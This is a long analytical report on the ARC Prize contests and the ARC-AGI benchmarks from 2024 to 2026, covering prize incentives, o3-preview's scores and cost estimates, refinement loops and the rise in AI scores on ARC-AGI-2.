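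The prize is a more plausible cause of the autumn's gains. The record stood at 46% on 17 September and the ARChitects finished with 53.5%, so they must have gained at least seven points in under eight weeks. MindsAI gained nine and a half points in the same period. Two teams with similar scores near a deadline have good reason to keep improving their systems, although they might have done so for a smaller prize.

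Some of the rise may come from repeated testing, which gradually fits systems to the hidden tasks. All four contests used the same 100 private tasks, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that participants had received about 10,000 scores on them by the end of 2024. ARC Prize reduced daily submissions to limit this effect. Repeated testing is unlikely to explain most of the 22-point rise, because systems tested on a different set of hidden tasks improved by similar amounts.

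### Better models and more attention

Better language models also appeared around the time of the contest. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, a month before the contest began. The ARChitects built their system on a model that Nvidia released in August, and Guillermo Barbadillo, who came second among the prize-winners with 40%, used one that the Chinese company Alibaba released in September. Neither could have entered the same system a year earlier, however large the prize, because those models did not yet exist.

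MindsAI's improvement is harder to credit to new models. Chollet and colleagues report that the team built its system on a model from Salesforce's T5 series, an older family. The team still raised its score from 33% to 55.5%, presumably through better training and more practice puzzles.

Other researchers were also working along similar lines. ARC Prize wrote in September that the leading techniques resembled unpublished research at large laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Those laboratories had commercial reasons to want models that reason better. Researchers would probably have applied some of the ideas to the puzzles without a contest, though perhaps later and with less published about them.

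The effect of publicity is the hardest to separate from that of the money, because the organisers used the prize to attract publicity. Greg Kamradt, who helped run the contest, recalls in *How the cofounder of Zapier recruited me to run a $1M AI competition* that Knoop told him in early 2024, "We gotta blow this up". In June the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Chollet about the puzzles and the prize. ARC Prize counted 675,000 views of social media posts about the launch within about a day. *TIME*, Reuters and *New Scientist* had all mentioned the benchmark by September.

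A million-dollar prize attracts news coverage that a $20,000 prize does not, so the money could have had a large effect even if no serious researcher expected to win it. In that case the prize worked as advertising, and a sponsor might have achieved the same effect more cheaply by other means.

### The leaderboard without prizes

The second leaderboard offers a rough comparison. Its entrants saw the same publicity and worked in the same months, but their scores could not win them anything. The top scores were nonetheless close:

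| | Kaggle, with prizes | ARC-AGI-Pub, without prizes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score | 55.5% (MindsAI) | 53.6% (Berman) |
| Next best | 53.5% (the ARChitects) | 47.5% (Akyürek and Li's groups) |
| Third | 40% (Barbadillo and alijs) | 43% (Greenblatt) |
| Computing budget | about $10 | up to $10,000 |

The semi-private tasks differed from the private ones but were probably not easier. When ARC Prize ran icecuber's program on the semi-private tasks, it scored 17%, compared with 20.6% on the private tasks in 2020.

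*On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* recounts that Ryan Greenblatt had a result within a week of the launch. His method needed the internet, so he could not have entered it on Kaggle, and a cash prize for that system was not what attracted him. The same was true of Jeremy Berman, who later came top.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the groups around Akyürek and Li could still win paper awards. Li's group received $50,000 and Akyürek's $20,000, which together exceeded the whole prize fund for high scores. Second, entrants who were not competing for the high-score prizes had about 1,000 times the computing budget of those who were. That may have made up for a weaker incentive, so the similar scores do not prove that the cash had no effect. Still, people did get from the thirties to above 50% without competing for the high-score prizes.

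### What the money bought

MindsAI had the highest score on Kaggle but chose not to publish its code, which made it ineligible for a prize, so the $25,000 for first place went to the ARChitects. MindsAI had improved its system for five months and then passed up the only money its score could have earned, so keeping the method secret must have been worth more to the team than $25,000.

The grand prize may have been one reason MindsAI did not publish its method. The organisers had promised to repeat the contest every year until someone published a solution. With a score of 55.5%, the team could hope to win $600,000 or more later, and publishing would have given its method to every rival. If MindsAI reasoned like this, the grand prize discouraged the openness that the smaller prizes rewarded. The team may also have had commercial plans for the method.

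In 2025 MindsAI came third with 12.64% on ARC-AGI-2 and, unlike the year before, published its code. It received $5,000, a fifth of what it had turned down in 2024, so the size of the payment cannot explain the change. The team had less to protect by then, because it was well behind the leader and a long way from 85%.

Chollet and colleagues acknowledged after the 2024 contest that small prizes would not persuade large companies, or start-ups with outside investors, to share their work. The 2026 rules are stricter than the original ones, which let a team get a score and keep its code private. According to ARC Prize, participants must now publish their solutions before they receive an official private score.

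When teams did publish, later teams built on their work. NVARC, which won the 2025 contest, based its system on the ARChitects' 2024 entry. In 2026, Case and Danger combined NVARC's published system with their own program search, which uses no neural network. They could not have done this if NVARC had kept its code secret. Their paper, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, reports a score of 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Some researchers would have published anyway, as academics usually do, but Kaggle teams had no such habit, so the rule may have mattered a good deal for them.

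### The contests of 2025 and 2026

The 2025 contest ran from 26 March to 3 November and used ARC-AGI-2. The grand prize rose to $700,000, and again nobody claimed it. NVARC won with 24.03% at a computing cost of $0.20 per task. About as many teams took part as in 2024, and they submitted slightly fewer entries, but the number of papers submitted rose from 47 to 90. Interest among researchers grew even though the total prize money stayed about the same.

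Commercial systems scored far higher outside the contest. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20 per task. A system by the company Poetiq, which has Google's Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers, scored 54% for about $30 per task. These systems cost 11 and 150 times as much per task as NVARC's entry, so their higher scores do not show that the contest teams had worse ideas. But the companies improved their models even though they could not win the prize, since the models were unpublished and could not run offline on Kaggle. Publicity reached laboratories that were ineligible for the money, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all reported ARC scores for new models that year.

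ARC Prize 2026 offers $2 million. It has one track for ARC-AGI-2 and one for the games of ARC-AGI-3, along with awards for papers, which the organisers count as a third track. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* gives the terms for the games:

| Prize | Amount | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grand prize | $700,000 | first eligible system to score 100% |
| Top scores | $75,000 | five best teams |
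| Milestones | $75,000 | best published systems on 30 June and 30 September |

The milestone prizes pay teams to publish their code while the contest is still open, when it is most useful to others but teams have the most reason to keep it secret. Tufa Labs won the first one with a system that plays by writing and running Python code. Reki, in second place, and Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, in third, both started from a template that ARC Prize had published.

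All three relied on open models from large companies. According to ARC Prize (2026), Tufa Labs attributed its gains to better base models and to letting the model see images of the game, and found that hand-made tools made its system worse. If that is right, much of a contest's progress can depend on when a company releases its next model, whatever the size of the prize. Commercial systems are well ahead on the games too. ARC Prize reported a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

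Teams have until 2 November 2026 to submit their systems, and ARC Prize has scheduled the results for 4 December.

### How to separate money from attention and timing

Isolating the effect of money would require changing the prize while publicity and the available models stayed the same. The increase from $500,000 to $600,000 in September 2024 comes closest to that. Teams had submitted 7,368 entries before the increase, or about 75 a day, and submitted more than 10,000 in the under eight weeks after it, or about 190 a day. But entries tend to increase before any deadline, and ARC Prize announced the larger prize together with larger paper awards and a tour of universities, so the faster pace is weak evidence about the effect of the extra $100,000.

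A fairer test would be to publish several sets of puzzles of equal difficulty at the same time, publicize them equally and assign them prizes of different sizes at random. If the sets with larger prizes attracted more teams or higher scores, the money would be the likely cause. Nobody has done this with ARC. A cheaper but less reliable option would be to ask the 2024 entrants when they began work on the puzzles, how they heard of the contest and whether they would have entered for $20,000.

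The effect of timing is easier to test because so much of the code is public. Researchers could rebuild the ARChitects' system on a model available in early 2023 and run it on the private tasks under the 2024 limits. If it scored near 50%, that would mean the models had been good enough before the prize and the field had lacked the method, or people willing to work on it. A score near 30% would mean that the contest happened to open around the time the models became good enough.

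## What did OpenAI's o3 achieve in December 2024, and at what cost?

OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, at about $27 per task. With about 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%, at about $4,560 per task. No system had passed 85% on hidden tasks before. Both costs are estimates, because OpenAI never sold that version of the model. The o3 it released in April 2025 scored no more than 61%. By 2026, other models could match the 87.5% for less than a dollar per task.

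### The test of 20 December

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports the test results, which ARC Prize presented with OpenAI. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran the model, now known as o3-preview, at two settings that differed in the number of samples, or separate attempts at a task from which the system draws its answer.

| Tasks | Setting | Samples per task | Tokens in total | Score | Time per task |
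| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-private (100) | low | 6 | 33.5 million | 75.7% | 1.3 min |
| Semi-private (100) | high | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 87.5% | 13.8 min |
| Public evaluation (400) | low | 6 | 111 million | 82.8% | – |
| Public evaluation (400) | high | 1,024 | 9.5 billion | 91.5% | – |

People had averaged 60.2% on the public evaluation tasks with two attempts, and o3-preview scored more than 20 points higher even at the low setting. At the high setting, o3-preview failed about 9% of the public tasks, including some that ARC Prize considers straightforward for people. This left it below the panel's score, since at least one person had solved almost every task.

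The result could not win the grand prize because outsiders cannot run o3 offline, as *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* points out. ARC Prize also mentioned that a large ensemble of low-compute contest entries could by then score 81% on the private set. No single entry had passed 55.5%, but the teams' combined entries could evidently solve many of the same kinds of puzzles as o3.

The high setting solved about 12 more of the 100 semi-private tasks than the low one. At current prices, solving those extra tasks cost about $453,000, or $38,000 each. On average, a tenfold increase in computation raised the score by about five points.

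### Three prices for one test

ARC Prize knew how many tokens the model had used, but OpenAI had not set a price for them. ARC Prize therefore borrowed the price of a related model, and it has changed that model twice:

| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | Low setting, per task | High setting, per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | about $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
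| March 2025 | about $600 | $200 | about $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize withheld the cost of the high setting on the day of the announcement. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* recorded the original cost of the low setting on the 400 public tasks as $6,677, or about $17 per task. The $20 and $3,400 figures for the semi-private tasks come from ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025). These figures imply the same price per token as ARC Prize's costs for o1, OpenAI's previous reasoning model.

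In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1, and the estimates rose tenfold. The $34,000 in the table is the token count multiplied by that price. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, which its current estimates use, except for one line in its table that still uses the o1-pro price. That line lists $66,772 for the low setting on the public tasks, but at o3-pro's price of $80 per million, the 111 million tokens cost $8,880, or about $22 per task.

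The price of o3-pro is probably the best of the three to use, because o3-pro is the closest relative of o3-preview that OpenAI sold at a known price. But it is a retail price for a different product, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what the test cost the company. The choice of price also affects whether the low setting qualified for ARC Prize's public leaderboard, which had a spending limit of $10,000. ARC Prize ranked it first there, but at the o1-pro price, the 100 semi-private tasks alone would have cost about $20,000.

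### Long chains of thought, many times over

OpenAI has published little about how o3 works. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), OpenAI described o1 as the product of reinforcement learning on chains of thought. In such training, the model writes many chains of thought, and the training algorithm rewards the good ones by adjusting the model's weights to make similar chains more likely. A computer can assign the reward if the problem has a checkable answer, as in mathematics or programming. ARC Prize guessed that OpenAI used such checks where it could and human judgements elsewhere.

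The other known ingredient is repeated sampling. OpenAI had ARC Prize set the number of samples separately from the model's reasoning effort, ARC Prize later explained. On the semi-private tasks, a sample averaged about 56,000 tokens at both settings. The high setting therefore did not make the model think longer in any one attempt, but made about 171 times as many attempts. They could run side by side, which explains why the time per task rose only about tenfold. (On the public tasks, ARC Prize's figures imply samples only half as long at the high setting as at the low one, and it does not explain why.)

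OpenAI has not disclosed how o3-preview picked its answer from the samples. ARC Prize says systems of this kind use a vote or some other form of consensus. If o3-preview took a vote, 1,024 samples could work better than six. Suppose the model finds the correct grid in 5% of its samples and every wrong grid is different. In six samples, the correct grid appears at least twice only about 3% of the time. In 1,024 samples, it appears about 51 times, while each wrong grid appears only once. But if the model produces two particular wrong grids more often than the correct one, more samples will not help, because it can submit only two grids.

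### Chollet's conjecture

Chollet, who wrote ARC Prize's analysis of the result, conjectured that o3 can recombine what it has learned, which in his view base models cannot do. He suggested that it searches through possible chains of thought, each of which works as a program written in ordinary language, and that a second model might judge which ones are promising. He compared this to Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero used to explore possible moves and concentrate on the best.

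Chollet himself called this speculation. The token counts also fit a simpler account, in which the model writes 6 or 1,024 separate chains of thought and the software chooses among them. In its analysis of DeepSeek's models, ARC Prize labelled o3-preview as using "search + sampling" and o1 as using no search, but said it could only speculate about closed systems.

Whether the conjecture is true also depends on what counts as a search over programs. ARC Prize (2025) wrote a year later that a chain of thought "can be interpreted as a natural language program". By that definition, any model that tries a rule, finds that it fails and tries another is searching over programs, so the conjecture is almost certainly true but not very informative. It would be more informative to learn that o3 uses a separate evaluator to steer a branching search, but OpenAI has not confirmed that it does.

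Chollet noted that such a system cannot check a chain of thought by running it on the demonstrations, as software could with Greenblatt's Python programs. Another model has to judge whether the reasoning is sound, and that model may be wrong about an unfamiliar puzzle.

He also wrote that the system relied on chains of thought labelled by human experts. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon showed that a reasoning model could do without them by training R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone. Its sister model, R1, also learned from human-labelled examples. ARC Prize measured similar scores for the two on the semi-private tasks, 14% for R1-Zero and 15.8% for R1. Both are far below o3-preview's 75.7%, so they do not show whether human-labelled examples mattered for reaching that level.

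### Training on the public tasks

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 300 tasks, 75% of the public training set, and gave no further details. This makes the jump from earlier models harder to interpret, because part of it may come from familiarity with coloured grids and the usual kinds of rule.

In OpenAI's defence, the public training set is meant for training, and the hidden tasks have different rules. OpenAI may also have made variations of the 300 tasks, but other teams had trained on hundreds of thousands of ARC-like puzzles without coming close to o3's 75.7% on hidden tasks.

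The gap between the public and semi-private scores was seven points at the low setting and four at the high one, less than the ten that ARC Prize treats as a sign of overfitting. The semi-private score is therefore probably a fair measure of what o3-preview could do with new ARC tasks. It is a less reliable guide to how the model would have done without any practice on the format. ARC Prize said it had not tested a version without the ARC training. Such a test would need the same model and the same number of samples, so only OpenAI could arrange it.

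### The o3 that went on sale

The model that OpenAI released as o3 in April 2025 did much worse. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% on the semi-private tasks at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. The medium test was missing seven answers, which ARC Prize counted as wrong. Had all seven been correct, the score would have been 60%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the model scored at most 3% at either setting.

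At high effort, the model at first answered only 37 of the 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but it tended to finish easier tasks sooner, so ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard. By June, ARC Prize had a complete result of 60.8% at $0.50 per task. o3-pro scored 59.3% at $4.16 per task.

OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from o3-preview. The released model could read images, had less test-time compute and had been trained further for use as a chatbot. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC tasks, although its training data probably included some from the internet.

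The 15-point drop from 75.7% to 60.8% doesn't measure the effect of the ARC training, because many other things changed at the same time. Less computation was probably an important cause of the drop. At $80 per million tokens, $4.16 buys about 52,000 tokens, slightly fewer than o3-preview used for one sample, and o3-preview made six samples even at its low setting.

### How much came from test-time compute?

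OpenAI's o1 is a useful comparison because ARC Prize tested it at three levels of effort:

| System | Average tokens per task | Semi-private score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1, low | 7,000 | 20.5% |
| o1, medium | 13,000 | 31% |
| o1, high | 22,000 | 35% |
| o3-preview, low | 335,000 | 75.7% |
| o3-preview, high | 57 million | 87.5% |

o1 scored 14.5 points higher with about three times as much thinking time. Models of this kind tend to gain a similar number of points each time computation grows by the same factor. ARC Prize noted that Greenblatt had found the same pattern when he varied the number of programs GPT-4o wrote.

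If o1's scores had kept rising like this, at the average rate between low and high effort, o1 would have reached about 70% at 335,000 tokens. The improvement had already slowed between medium and high effort, and at that slower rate o1 would have reached about 56%. Test-time compute would then explain between half and five-sixths of the 41-point difference between o1 at high effort and o3-preview at the low setting. Better training, including the practice on ARC tasks, would explain the rest.

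This estimate is rough because it extends a short curve to 15 times the computation and treats several separate samples as one long chain of thought. Nobody has tested o1 with that much computation.

The contribution of training to o1's own scores is even harder to isolate. On the semi-private tasks, o1-preview beat GPT-4o by 13 points. It also took 70 hours on the 400 public tasks, compared with 30 minutes for GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning taught o1-preview to use that time well, so the gain came from both the training and the extra time.

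Chollet wrote of o3's scores, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." He was right in practice, because reaching those scores with Greenblatt's method would have been far too expensive. But Greenblatt's 43% with GPT-4o shows that an older model could achieve a large part of what Chollet called a qualitative shift in AI.

### The price of a score since then

In its report on o3-preview, ARC Prize estimated that paying a person cost about $5 per task, a fifth of the cost of the model's low setting. It expected machines to become competitive with people fairly soon, which happened within six months. The released o3 scored about as well as the average tester for $0.50 per task, less than the $2 that online workers had earned.

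| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, low | 75.7% | $27 |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, high | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| June 2025 | OpenAI's released o3, high | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| November 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| November 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think | 87.5% | about $44 (provisional) |
| Early 2026 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |
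| First half of 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, low | 88.0% | $0.67 |

*Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post, gives the November 2025 prices, and ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* gives those for Opus 4.8. At its maximum setting, Opus 4.8 scored 92.5%, only 4.5 points more, for $2.33.

The cost of scoring about 75% fell from an estimated $27 with o3-preview to $0.49 eleven months later, a 54-fold drop, or about 80-fold a year. The annual rate is about 60-fold using the original $20 estimate for o3-preview, and over 700-fold using the March 2025 estimate of $200.

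The cost of scoring about 88% fell from $4,560 to $0.67 in under 18 months, or by at least 400-fold a year. This rate exaggerates the progress, because using 1,024 samples per task was a very wasteful way to gain the last 12 points. The 80-fold rate is a better measure, although it comes from comparing only two models.

By 2026 the test had little room left to measure progress in score or price. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% in July, at a slightly higher cost than earlier leaders. In ARC Prize's *Results*, ten models from June to November 2026 share the top score of 98.5%. The remaining points may come from tasks that are ambiguous, faulty or just unusually hard. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, scored 87.5% in August 2026, the same as o3-preview with 1,024 samples.

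Cheaper tokens account for much of the fall in cost. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the ten models at 98.5%, costs $3.75 per million output tokens at a discounted rate, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). At that price, the 335,000 tokens that o3-preview used per task would cost $1.26 instead of $27. To reach 50 cents, a model also has to use fewer tokens per task.

Newer models may need fewer tokens partly because they have seen more such puzzles. ARC Prize believes models have overfitted to both grid versions of the benchmark, though it can't tell whether companies intended this. As evidence, it cites Gemini 3 Deep Think, which named the correct colours for the digits in a task although the prompt did not mention ARC or colours. The price per task leaves out the cost of training, so a company that trains its model on grid puzzles can make each answer look cheaper than it was.

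## How long did people lead on the harder second version?

People led on ARC-AGI-2 for a little over ten months, measured against the average tester's score of 60%. ARC Prize released the puzzles in March 2025, and in May the best AI systems scored 3%. By early February 2026, a system that combined several commercial models had reached 72.9%, and in November the best model scored 95.8%. No system has matched the human panel's score of 100%, which is a result of how ARC Prize chose the tasks.

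### What changed in the puzzles

Chollet and his colleagues began work on the second version in late 2021, according to *ARC-AGI-2*. They kept the format, made the tasks harder, and removed or redesigned evaluation tasks that were susceptible to brute-force search. They also compared the remaining tasks with one another and dropped any so similar that one program would probably solve both.

The three evaluation sets (public, semi-private and private) have 120 tasks each. The designers sorted the tasks so that people's average success differed by no more than one percentage point between sets, which makes scores on different sets easier to compare than before.

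The new tasks generally have larger grids, more objects and more ideas per task. Vahdati and colleagues put the average solution at 2.7 steps, up from 1.3 in ARC-AGI-1. Four public tasks show what makes the new puzzles hard:

- Task 898e7135 has several rules that interact. The solver crops the grid to a framed rectangle, resizes the coloured objects and fits each one into the hole of the same shape.
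- In cbebaa4b, every step depends on the one before. The solver places objects one after another, and the position and orientation of each depend on where the last one went.
- In b5ca7ac4, the rule depends on context. The solver stacks shapes at the side of the grid, and a cue such as the colour of a shape's outline determines whether it goes left or right.
- Task e3721c99 defines its own symbols. Coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key, and every other shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes.

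Here is a simplified puzzle in the style of the last one, in which 2 stands for red, 3 for green and 5 for grey:

```
input                    output
2 2 2 . 3 3 3 3 3        2 2 2 . 3 3 3 3 3
2 . 2 . 3 . 3 . 3        2 . 2 . 3 . 3 . 3
2 2 2 . 3 3 3 3 3        2 2 2 . 3 3 3 3 3
. . . . . . . . .        . . . . . . . . .
5 5 5 5 . . 5 5 5        2 2 2 2 . . 3 3 3
5 . . 5 . . 5 . 5        2 . . 2 . . 3 . 3
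5 . . 5 . . 5 5 5        2 . . 2 . . 3 3 3
5 5 5 5 . . 5 . 5        2 2 2 2 . . 3 . 3
. . . . . . 5 5 5        . . . . . . 3 3 3
```

The key at the top pairs one hole with red and two holes with green. The size of a hole doesn't matter, so the grey shape on the left becomes red. A solver who had learned "one hole means red" would fail if another pair had a key with different colours. The solver has to recognise that the rectangles are instructions and read them again for each pair.

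These scores on the semi-private tasks date from May 2025:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's o3, medium | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini, high | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| The ARChitects' 2024 entry | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| Icecuber's 2020 program | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 | 21.2% | 0.9% |

Icecuber's brute-force program solved about two of the 120 tasks, so the designers had largely blocked that approach. But the other systems' scores fell at least as steeply. Icecuber's score fell about elevenfold and o3's about eighteenfold, so the table doesn't show that the new tasks are harder for brute force than for other methods. ARC Prize does not treat scores below 5% as meaningful, since lucky guesses can produce them.

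### From 3% to 95.8%

| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | o3, medium | 3.0% | – |
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner (private set) | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Late 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45.1% | $77.16 |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's system with Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $31 |
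| December 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | – |
| February 2026 | Johan Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% | $3.64 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | – |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | – |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 | 95.0% | – |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | – |

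The scores from June 2026 onwards come from ARC Prize, whose results table gives no costs and sometimes combines several OpenAI models in one row. The row for GPT-5.6 includes a model called Sol, and the row for GPT-6 includes Astra.

At the end of 2025, Poetiq and GPT-5.2 Pro were about six points below the average tester. AI may have passed the average tester a little before Land's result, because Poetiq had also run its system with GPT-5.2. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* suggested that this combination could do significantly better than earlier ones on the official hidden tasks.

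The choice of human average hardly changes how long people led. Land's score of 72.9% is above both the 60% and the 66% that ARC Prize has reported, but below the 75% average that counts every task equally. Gemini 3 Deep Think passed 75% in the same month. On ARC-AGI-1, by comparison, people had stayed ahead of AI for five years.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than the average human tester at a cost of $3.64 per task. ARC Prize had estimated that human work needed to cost $2 to $5 per task, so people had lost most of their price advantage as well as their lead in accuracy.

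GPT-6.2's score of 95.8% corresponds to 115 of the 120 tasks. ARC Prize reports that three other models scored 94.2% or more in the autumn of 2026, so the test no longer separates the leading models by much.

### A refinement loop, step by step

ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop". In a refinement loop, a system proposes an answer or a program, checks it, and uses the result to improve it. Greenblatt and Berman had already done this in 2024. Poetiq's system is a well-documented later example because the company published its code and ARC Prize tested the same model with and without the system. According to The Decoder, it has a language model write code for each puzzle, runs and checks the code, fixes the errors, and combines several independent runs.

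On the stacking puzzle b5ca7ac4, the loop might go like this:

1. The model looks at the demonstration pairs and writes a program that stacks every shape on the left.
2. The software runs the program on the demonstration inputs and compares the results with the correct outputs. Shapes with one outline colour are in the right place, but shapes with the other colour should be on the right.
3. The model receives the program and its errors, notices that the misplaced shapes share an outline colour, and adds a condition to the code.
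4. The software runs the new version. If it still fails on any pair, the model revises it again. If it reproduces all the pairs, the software runs it on the test grid.
5. Other runs start from scratch and may arrive at different programs. The system compares their answers before it submits two.

According to ARC Prize, the loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per task. On a set of 120 tasks, that means solving about 28 more for about $3,600 extra, or $130 for each additional task solved. Poetiq itself reported a similar score with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per task, which would be a gain of about 16 points over the model alone.

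Google's own way of raising the score was Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons at much greater length. In late 2025 it scored nine points less than Poetiq's system and cost more than twice as much. Some of that reasoning is unnecessary. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro found the answer with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Deep Think used 138,000.

But a better model, GPT-5.2 Pro, matched Poetiq's 54% in the same month. IntuitionLabs, citing OpenAI, lists 17.6% for GPT-5.1 and 52.9% for the standard GPT-5.2, so the update added 35 points, about one and a half times as many as Poetiq's loop. ARC Prize had expected companies to build such loops into their models eventually. The companies may have done so, but they publish too little about their systems for outsiders to tell.

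A refinement loop needs a model that gets reasonably close and a check that shows what went wrong. ARC puzzles suit this method unusually well because every task comes with solved examples. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) describes a similar method that, by the company's own measurements, made cheap models two to three times as good at these puzzles. With Gemini 3.1 Pro it reached 95%, months before any OpenAI model in ARC Prize's table did, but ARC Prize did not verify that score.

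ARC Prize uses the term broadly enough to include test-time training, where the loop improves a network's weights instead of a program's code. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won the top paper award in 2025, has only 7 million weights. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, both stored as numbers. The network updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats this up to 16 times. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, more than o3 scored in May. CompressARC, with 76,000 weights, trains from scratch on a single puzzle by looking for the most compact description of it. It scored 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

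### Land's alternative to refinement

Johan Land, an independent researcher, reached 72.9% with a different method. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, he reports that repeated refinement made his results worse because it reduced the variety of ideas. A model that starts with a wrong rule may keep repairing it instead of looking for another.

Land's system therefore collects up to 29 answers from leading models. Some models work from text, some from images of the grids, and some write code. If the early answers agree, the system stops to save money. Otherwise, three judges (also language models) each read all the answers and the reasoning behind them, then pick a first and a second choice. A first choice earns two points and a second choice one, and the two grids with the most points become the system's two attempts.

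Suppose 12 of the answers are wrong grid A, six are wrong grid B and two are the correct grid C. A majority vote would submit A and B and fail. If two judges rank C first and the third ranks it second, C gets five points and is submitted, which solves the task. In Land's run on the public tasks, judging solved seven more test cases than a majority vote would have and accounted for 13% of the total cost.

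The system as a whole beat the best single model of the time by 18.7 points. Land's finding against refinement does not necessarily conflict with Poetiq's success, because Poetiq's loop checks code against known outputs, which can expose a wrong rule, and its separate runs preserve some variety. Some of Land's candidates could also run code while working on a puzzle.

None of the 29 candidate models solved the public task 3dc255db from its three demonstrations. The task contains shapes that a person might see as spaceships, each with coloured particles inside it near the exhaust. The solver has to take the particles out and line them up at the nose, so that the ship grows longer in its direction of travel. The rule is easy to state once one sees the shapes as ships with a front and a back.

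### Why contest entries stayed behind

Entries in the 2025 contest had to run offline, without commercial models, on four NVIDIA L4 graphics processors and attempt 240 tasks in 12 hours, an average of three minutes per task. The winning team, NVARC, consisted of two people from NVIDIA who adapted an open model with about 4 billion weights. They combined test-time training in the style of the ARChitects with parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model, and trained the system beforehand on many artificial puzzles.

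The open models of the time were also weaker, so hardware was only part of the problem. Imbue reached 34% using open models without the contest's limits, and called that a record. Open models have since improved a great deal. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 72.9% in September 2026, the same as Land's whole system in February, though nobody has shown that it could do so within the contest's limits.

NVARC's $0.20 per task is less a sign of thrift than a consequence of the rules. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* puts the contest's computing budget at $50. Multiplying $0.20 by 240 tasks gives $48, so almost any entry that ran for the full 12 hours would have cost about the same. (The page itself divides the $50 among 120 tasks, which would allow $0.42 each. The limit of roughly $2.50 that ARC Prize has given elsewhere fits neither count.)

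The commercial figures are retail prices, and neither group's figures include the cost of training, so they allow only a rough comparison. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, a far larger model than NVARC's entry, cost four times as much per task and scored only seven points more. Commercial systems led by a wide margin only at higher prices, when they could spend dollars on each puzzle and contest entries could not.

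Vahdati and colleagues divide scores by cost, which gives NVARC 120 points per dollar and Land's system two. That measure favours systems that stop early. A useless program that solved only one task in 120, at a tenth of a cent per task, would get more than 800 points per dollar. It is more informative to compare systems' scores at a given cost, or their costs at a given score.

The 2026 contest again sets a target of 85% on the private tasks. It is the last contest to include ARC-AGI-2, so the top score will win the grand prize even if nobody reaches the target, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*.

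### Was the drop a fundamental limit?

In March 2026, Vahdati and colleagues argued that AI systems of every kind scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and that this pointed to "fundamental limitations in compositional generalization", the ability to combine familiar ideas in new ways. Later scores make that hard to maintain:

| System | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Relative drop |
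| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3, medium | May 2025 | 53.0% | 3.0% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | 54.2% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93.0% | 68.8% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | 96.0% | 84.6% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 5% |
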